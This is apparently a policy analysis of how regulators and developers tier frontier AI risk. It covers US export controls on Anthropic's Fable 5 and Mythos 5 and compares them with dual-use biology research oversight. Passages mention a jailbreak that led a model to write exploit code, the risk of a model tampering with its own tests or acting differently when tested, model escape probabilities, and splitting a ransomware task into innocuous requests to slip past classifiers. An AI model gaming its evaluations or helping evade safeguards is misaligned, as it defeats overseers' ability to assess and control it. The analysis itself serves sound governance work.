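Mythos came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable. Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. Returning Mythos first makes sense if officials mainly cared about who was using the models, because Mythos had few users and Anthropic knew who they were. The listed organisations were now in the restricted tier, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

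### What Amazon found

The first letter followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the researchers had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

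David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described a much more serious discovery. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In his account, export controls were a last resort. In the letter itself, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

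Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Chinese military intelligence would probably not have needed Fable for this work, since Kimi K2.7 could do it.

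Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also objected that other public models posed the same risks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Their open letter later gathered over 100 signatures, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. The letter argued that models like Mythos are not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities and that the controls had taken the best tools away from defenders.

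The objection is convincing for the flaws in Amazon's report, but less so for the underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. A jailbreak demonstrated on easy flaws might also have worked on hard ones, and Fable would then have given attackers a new capability. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such capability, but it had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

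The government has published much less to support its view. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its launch and approved the release.

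### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic says that in the few cases that still get through, the model may reveal something, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It regarded the work that the technique had unlocked as harmless, routine defence, but blocked it more strongly and accepted more false alarms to get Fable back on the market.

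Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign technical staff to help the officials run tests, to supply computing power, and to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

Lutnick did not say publicly which of these changes had been necessary. His second letter mentioned "significant progress" and a commitment to work on standards and releases. Another developer would learn little from the letter about how to get a similar order lifted.

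### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

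The second power concerns specific countries, but Lutnick applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using such a risk to justify a worldwide requirement. The law on emerging technologies also provides for an interagency and public notice process. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Lutnick had followed it. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one.

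A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. The prompt travels to a server, and a few paragraphs come back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, the text it produces, and access to the running model.

Weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But the lawyer never receives them, and a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government. BIS still had an entry for model weights on its list in June but was not enforcing it, and Lutnick did not rely on it.

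Text the models produce might count as controlled technology in some cases. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack but would not cover a contract summary. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

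Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not enough if it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside its controls, provided no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

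The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories copy abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to the model looks more like handing over the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good comparison, and distillation would also justify limiting bulk queries much more easily than banning one question from a lawyer in Toronto.

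Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January to bring remote access under export law. They argue the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. This is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Under the existing rules, the critics have the better argument about ordinary users, but the government's case is stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never resolve the dispute.

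### The voluntary system of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for powerful models. He had cancelled an earlier version more than a week before that, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Newstex reports concerns that the 90 days the earlier version gave the government to review models would be too burdensome.

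The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. All of this is voluntary. The order states that its section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

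The developer of a covered model can therefore release it without asking permission. The disclaimer did not prevent the Commerce Department from using its separate powers under export law. In his July testimony, reported by S&P Global, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the distribution of a model if its developer bypassed the voluntary process. A developer can still decline to take part, but the June order gives it good reason to fear the consequences. When the controls ended, Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

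### After the 60-day deadline

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August, the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

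The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House decided to keep the framework private anyway, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Companies outside the process therefore do not know on what terms officials would handle their models, and allied governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners. In June, the administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

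Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer has to choose whether to join without seeing the rules, which its largest competitors helped to shape.

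At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, this one on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, without a licence order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released the model to a "small group of trusted partners" after showing officials what it could do. Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company, reports that the developer had shared the partners' participation with the government. It is unclear from this wording whether officials could reject a partner.

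OpenAI presented the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. The public release followed on 9 July.

For those 13 days, GPT-5.6 Sol was in the restricted tier. Customers outside the group could not join by meeting a list of conditions, as security teams can under Anthropic's verification programme. OpenAI had agreed to a request and Anthropic had received an order, but the effect on their customers was much the same. Only a few organisations known to the government had each company's new model while other customers waited.

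### What a letter or a secret test gains and loses

Officials can issue and reverse a letter quickly. If a jailbreak really does unlock a cyber weapon, months of public comment would give attackers time to use it. Lutnick withdrew this letter after 18 days, while BIS took 18 months to delete the control on model weights after the administration announced that it would not enforce that control.

Other developers cannot tell what the rule is from a letter to one company. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a leading model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Lutnick never said he was applying that standard, but he did not publish another. The four House members asked him whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access, information that a published rule would normally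 include.

The lack of a standard also made the government's motives harder to judge. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The order may have been an honest response to Amazon's report, but the government could have defended it more easily if every developer had been required to pass the same test.

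William Reinsch, who once ran the government's export control office, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, while weak ones let adversaries obtain the technology. He sees no clear solution and doubts that any technical fix will be permanent. A foreign hospital that lost Fable overnight would have reason to keep a second supplier, even after access returned.

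A developer cannot easily design a model to fall just below a secret threshold, as Nvidia could design chips to fall just below a published limit. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of models' training data. Contamination of this kind made OpenAI doubt one of its own results for GPT-6 Astra. But secrecy also means that a developer cannot predict whether its next model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the National Security Agency treats similar models alike.

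The government could publish the procedure and still keep most of this advantage. Attackers would learn little from knowing how long a review takes, how officials protect a developer's secrets or how a company can contest a decision. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the administration is also withholding the evaluation criteria and the identities of the trusted partners. The government has a better case for withholding some of the criteria than for withholding the rest.

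For urgent cases, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could add an entry to its temporary class of controlled items. BIS would publish the technical features that concern it, and the control would apply to every developer whose model had them. BIS would have to describe dangerous cyber abilities precisely enough for companies to recognise them, which it found very difficult with intrusion software.

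## Dual-use biology: how research is sorted and sent up for review

Since 2012 the US government has also tried to describe dangerous biology precisely enough for scientists to recognise it in their own work. Patterson (2012), an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), acknowledged in the presentation *Dual Use Research of Concern* that most life-science research could conceivably be misused. The government therefore needed a way to identify the small share that could readily do serious harm.

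Two NIH-funded studies of how H5N1 bird flu spreads had made the problem urgent. In November 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. After the scientists revised their papers and supplied more data, the board voted unanimously to support publishing one in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other with further changes. By then the experiments were over, so officials could only debate what to publish. In March 2012 the government issued a policy that moved review earlier, to research proposals and progress reports.

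### Two lists and a judgement

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set three tests. The project had to involve at least one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium or botulinum toxin. It also had to produce, or be reasonably expected to produce, at least one of seven effects:

- making the agent's consequences more harmful
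- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, without a clinical or agricultural justification
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent on the list

Finally, officials had to judge whether someone could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a broad scale.

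Either list alone would have covered far too much research. The agent list would have included a team developing a better test for Ebola, and the effect list a team studying antibiotic resistance in a common gut bacterium. Neither project met both conditions, so neither needed the third test. The agent list was also quick to apply, because scientists know which organism they work with. The third test was much harder to apply. Patterson described it as more of a judgement call than reviews of research on animals or human subjects, and noted that scientists' training does not usually cover how others might misuse their work.

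Research that met all three tests was in the escalation-required tier. The funding agency weighed its risks and benefits and agreed with the scientists on a plan that could change the experiment, add security or limit publication. If these measures were not enough, the agency could refuse to fund the research. A 2014 policy gave institutions a formal part in the review. HHS, the federal health department, explained that this was because institutions are most familiar with the research in their own facilities. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) emphasises that these policies aimed to oversee such research, not to prohibit it.

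### What the lists missed

The 15 agents included no coronaviruses, although SARS had caused an international outbreak in 2003. In October 2014 the White House paused funding for selected "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such experiments give an organism a new or enhanced ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a separate review of enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but only HHS set up such a review.

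The original lists did not cover every biosecurity concern and could hold up research that posed little danger, according to a National Academies report described in Chemistry World's *Regulations may overlook studies of concern and needlessly hamper other work*.

The effects of research can be as hard to classify as the agents involved. In an NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, published in 2016, researchers combined parts of several bat coronaviruses. The modified viruses could infect human cells, but so could the original. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have applied. Others replied that the work had not enhanced transmissibility, and NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 review covered it. Whether work counts as enhancement depends on the baseline, which here was the unmodified virus, just as uplift from an AI model depends on what it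 is compared with.

### Category 1 and Category 2

In May 2024 the government merged these rules. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept the three-part test but applied it to two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | All "select agents" and toxins under federal regulation, all pathogens in the highest risk group and most in the next | Any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease, or that the work may turn into one |
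| **Expected effects** | Nine, mostly close to those of 2012 | Easier spread, worse disease or better immune evasion in humans; or work with extinct or already enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| **Final judgement** | Others could misuse the results to do serious harm with little or no modification | The resulting pathogen may significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security |
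| **Reviewers** | Institution and funding agency | Institution, funding agency and its parent department |
| **Lowest rank of final decider** | Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career managers | Assistant secretary, or a deputy assistant secretary acting for one |

An official legally responsible for funding decisions can also make the final choice in either category. Research that fits both categories counts as Category 2.

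Category 1 still depends mainly on named organisms, while Category 2 depends on what a pathogen can do, so it can include one that nobody had thought to list. For both, an effect is "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". The definition excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no percentage, so careful committees could still disagree about whether an effect qualifies.

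### A bird flu project on its way up

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of whether a bird flu virus could adapt to spread more easily among people. Under the 2024 policy, the lead scientist makes the first assessment and tells NIH in the proposal that the work may be in Category 2. NIH then reviews the proposal's scientific merit. If NIH is interested in funding the study, it notifies the university.

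A university committee of at least five people checks the scientist's assessment. Anyone involved in the project or with a direct financial interest in it must step aside. The committee agrees that the project is Category 2, and the university reports this to NIH within 30 days of the review. The university has 90 days from the decision to send a plan for reducing the risks, which the committee prepares with the scientist. The scientist can appeal the classification within the university.

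NIH checks the university's conclusion and refers the project to its parent department, HHS. HHS's reviewers must work in offices that do not report directly to the head of the agency that would fund the research. They ask whether the benefits justify the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the team could respond quickly to an accident. They then make a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

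The government aims to finish its review within 90 days of receiving the plan. Together with the university's 90 days, this could add about six months to the ordinary grant process. If NIH approves the study, the team reports twice a year. A Category 1 project would follow the same route up to NIH, which would make the decision itself.

A team whose work unexpectedly moves into either category must stop and notify both the university and the agency. In an emergency, a cabinet secretary can suspend the process for all research on a particular agent for 180 days at a time.

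### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accuses the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. Trump also told agencies to pause or end funding for such work. In a notice dated 18 June, NIH gave institutions until 30 June to review all their projects (Elliott 2025).

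The pause affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had explicitly left the tuberculosis bacterium out of Category 1, apparently for similar reasons.

The replacement was more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July.

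### From a reason for review to a ban

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) returns to the seven effects of 2012, in almost the same words, but replaces the agent list with a broader scope that covers biological toxins and any microorganism or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. The effects were previously a reason for review and are now the basis of a ban. The government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the effects and could have "significant negative societal consequences". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

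Research that only "could potentially" produce one of the effects, with similar consequences, is in the escalation-required tier. The scientist and the university assess it, and a new independent review body advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days. The reviewers mainly confirm that the project does not fall under the ban. The bird flu team would probably get no funding, because it wants to learn how the virus could spread more easily, though in 2024 it could have argued that the benefits justified the risks.

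The new policy has a single review body for the whole government, whereas the 2024 policy left each department to organise its own. But unlike the 2024 policy, it does not specify how senior the official who makes the final funding decision must be.

Scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist or university that answers falsely or fails to report dangerous results can lose its funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The ban covers federal money, so a private company can still do the research, although the administration is considering further rules.

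Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. It is unclear whether they met these deadlines. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 pause continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### Are the terms too vague?

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. One such supporter, Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, quoted by 虎嗅网, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, considers the policy an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general.

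The text gives them good reason for concern. Whether research is banned or reviewed depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" of an effect and a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but the policy defines only the second. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to new medicines against its possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. The policy also permits "potential" gain-of-function research after review, but its definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for carrying out such research.

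Universities will have to interpret all this first, and some are poorly equipped to do so. MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, warned during an earlier consultation that at some institutions a single person oversees all research. Without a short list of agents, that person has far more to investigate. The penalties also give a cautious university a reason to send harmless projects for review or drop them.

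Delaying research also carries risks. ASM, a society of microbiologists, argues that stopping these broad categories of research will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. An ASM officer would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training. The policy allows a 30-day review in some emergencies and for research critical to national security, but an ordinary tuberculosis project would not qualify.

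The best argument for broad terms is that a list can include only dangers that someone has already recognised. The 2012 list did not include coronaviruses. No list of existing pathogens could include "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, because nobody has made one. Some scientists fear that such microbes could threaten all life on Earth, and the new policy bans federal funding for creating them. An advisory board had already recommended covering a wider range of agents in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) argued that officials should give public safety due weight alongside researchers' concerns, because a pathogen can cross borders and endanger people who had no say in the research.

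*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but its broad terms make it unclear. Broad terms work well for choosing which projects to review, because a harmless project caught by them only has to be reviewed. When the same terms define a ban, a harmless project may be stopped. The 2024 policy handled this better because it widened the range of agents but let officials approve research after examining it.

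### What AI developers could borrow

Biologists can name the pathogen they plan to use, and inspectors can visit the laboratory. The 2024 policy provided for such visits and required institutions to account for the agents they produced and destroy those they no longer needed. Inspectors could check the security around an AI model in the same way, but they could not tell from its weights whether it could help someone make a weapon. They would have to infer that from tests.

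The difference between biology and AI is smaller for effects than for agents, because biologists also have to predict what an experiment will do. But they usually design the experiment around a particular change, so reviewers know what to ask about before work begins. AI developers train models to be generally capable and discover many specific abilities afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. AI therefore has no close equivalent to a list of agents. Training compute is a similarly quick first check, but it is a much weaker clue to a model's dangers than a pathogen's name is to the pathogen's.

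Having the institution that does the work review it first also suits AI, since a developer knows its model better than any outsider. But in biology a funding agency checks the university's conclusion, while most AI developers' frameworks leave the decision inside the company. AI developers can also easily name one person to make the final decision, as OpenAI has done with its chief executive. The 2024 biology policy, however, made the department's reviewers more independent than OpenAI's advisory group.

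The rule that scientists must stop and report unexpected results would also work for AI training, if the developer agreed in advance who could let the work resume. A 90-day review could work for the release of a major model, but not for the millions of requests people send to it.

The government enforces its rules on biology research mainly by attaching conditions to the money it gives universities. This doesn't work for most leading AI models, because private investors and customers fund them. It also leaves a large gap in biology, where the private sector does a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to an estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

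The biology policies barely address AI. The 2024 version encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could help design dangerous agents. The 2026 version does not ban purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new agents, unless it involves foreign countries or organisations of concern. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor how AI is used in biology. For now, the limits on what information an AI model may give a biologist come mainly from developers' own rules, such as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's biological thresholds.

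## Why the boundaries between categories move

American officials have rewritten the biology rules several times since 2012. AI developers, the European Union and BIS have also revised their lists, and a model or request can change category even when nobody edits the text. Five causes account for most of these changes: the baseline shifts, tests give uncertain or outdated results, one description covers both good and bad purposes, harmless pieces combine into something harmful, and commercial or political pressure influences revisions.

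### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI compares a model's biological weapons capabilities with the tools of 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Anthropic compares a model's ability to find software flaws with "other widely available models", so its baseline moves each time another company releases a better one. A moving baseline also explains why a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious in 2021 but is harmless today.

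Under a moving baseline, a single release can loosen the rules at every company. For example, five companies might block a certain kind of flaw-finding because no widely available model can do it. If a sixth company then releases a model that can, without safeguards, each of the five may move this work to a less restrictive category, even though its own models have not changed.

The case for a moving baseline is that blocking help that attackers can already get elsewhere mainly hurts legitimate users. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed standard also doesn't account for changes in the wider world, some of them unrelated to AI.

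A fixed baseline reveals the total when small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model is allowed to add up to 5% to the existing risk, 20 releases in a row can all comply and still leave the total about 2.7 times as high. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least make clear which kind of baseline they are using.

Companies also compare new models with their own earlier ones. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, meaning the danger that the model itself misbehaves, as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models, so risk can rise while the label stays the same.

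Comparisons with competitors are harder to justify. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons. To justify one, a company must establish that a competitor's model has the dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would struggle to determine this for a competitor's model.

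Even with perfect information, a developer that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Other risks grow with each additional model. More people will receive harmful medical advice if two chatbots give it instead of one, and if two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

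A moving baseline is easiest to defend for software flaws, because the information that helps an attacker also lets a defender repair the flaw. A fixed baseline suits biological weapons better, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. When a competing open model raises the baseline, the change is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can effectively recall published weights.

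### Tests that stop giving answers

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model scored about 100% on one cybersecurity benchmark, and the company concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. In AI research, Anthropic could have ruled out the next threshold from test scores alone if they were low enough, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that Opus 4.6, with the tools then available or expected soon, could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

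The sample was small, and all sixteen people in it work for the developer and have an interest in the result. Some of them also thought the answer would change if the model had sufficiently powerful software around it. In one test, an experimental setup more than doubled the performance Anthropic got with its standard setup. A model can therefore cross a threshold after release if someone builds better tools for it.

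Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the systems that were testing it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the related problem that AI systems may change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

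Published research can be further out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and could measure how far the tested models lagged in about 12,700 of them. The median paper used a model that trailed the best one publicly available at the time of the test by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this lag is growing. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

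The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not state when the researchers ran their tests. Among those that do, the gap is about a third as large. The papers cover fields such as medicine and law, so they do not show how developers test for weapons risks. But an official who based a threshold on this literature would probably underestimate what current models can do.

### What it costs to catch more attackers

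Better tests of a model would not reveal why someone is using it. The 2013 spyware controls covered defenders' tools because attackers and defenders used the same technique. Safety classifiers have the same difficulty with individual requests, since a harmful request can look the same as a legitimate one.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Out of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are malicious. The developer can choose between a looser classifier, which catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones, and a stricter one, which catches 99% and wrongly blocks 10%:

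| | Looser classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious requests blocked** | 950 | 990 |
| **Malicious requests let through** | 50 | 10 |
| **Legitimate requests blocked** | 19,980 | 99,900 |
| **Malicious share of all blocked requests** | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Even the looser classifier blocks about 21 legitimate requests for every malicious one, because legitimate requests are so much more common. The stricter classifier blocks 40 more malicious requests and 79,920 more legitimate ones, or about 2,000 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. The stricter classifier would not be worth using if those 40 requests were for help stealing game accounts, but it might be if they were for help growing a pathogen.

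The best setting also depends on how many requests are malicious. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the stricter classifier would block only about 200 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it stopped. A developer could reasonably move the boundary after a wave of attacks, even if the model and the classifier stayed the same.

The table understates how much a stricter classifier helps against people who keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting past the looser classifier and an 18% chance of getting past the stricter one. Attackers learn from each refusal, so both figures may be too low. Developers can also look for accounts that make repeated attempts.

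### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

A classifier that evaluates requests one at a time can miss a harmful project. Someone might ask for one program that encrypts a folder, a second that deletes old backups, and a third that displays a payment notice. Each has ordinary uses, but together they could form the core of a ransomware attack.

A person can divide a task among several companies' models. Williams and colleagues note that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. According to Bengio and colleagues, evaluations of chemical and biological risks generally assess single tools, so it is unclear whether they overestimate or underestimate what someone could do with several AI systems.

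Developers can treat each piece of a split-up task as suspicious, but banning help with encryption, for example, would block much of ordinary computing. Reviewing a user's whole history is more precise, but it requires keeping more data, which security teams may resist, and it misses requests made to a competitor's model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a similar problem with small chips that buyers could combine, and solved it by measuring performance density, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a series of requests.

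### Pressure on the people who revise the rules

Caputo and colleagues warn that companies may avoid proper risk management if it makes them less competitive, and that the pressure to do so will be greatest for the most powerful and riskiest systems. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its unconditional safety promise fits this prediction, since the company explained it partly by what competitors might do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Political pressure can loosen or tighten restrictions. In 2026 the US government made it easier to sell H200 chips to China and briefly made it almost impossible to offer Fable 5 to anyone.

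A company can also move a boundary by reinterpreting the text. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found no ambiguity. The text mostly supports them because it does not make autonomy a condition, although it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk.

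Some revisions correct a flawed rule, as when Anthropic ended its blanket ban on campaign content. Timing can help outsiders tell these corrections from changes made to suit a model's test scores. A company has less opportunity to fit a rule to the result if it loosens the rule before it knows how its next model will score.

### Tiers based on expected harm

Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025 recommended basing tiers on expected harm where possible. A developer would estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be, then place the model in a tier. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

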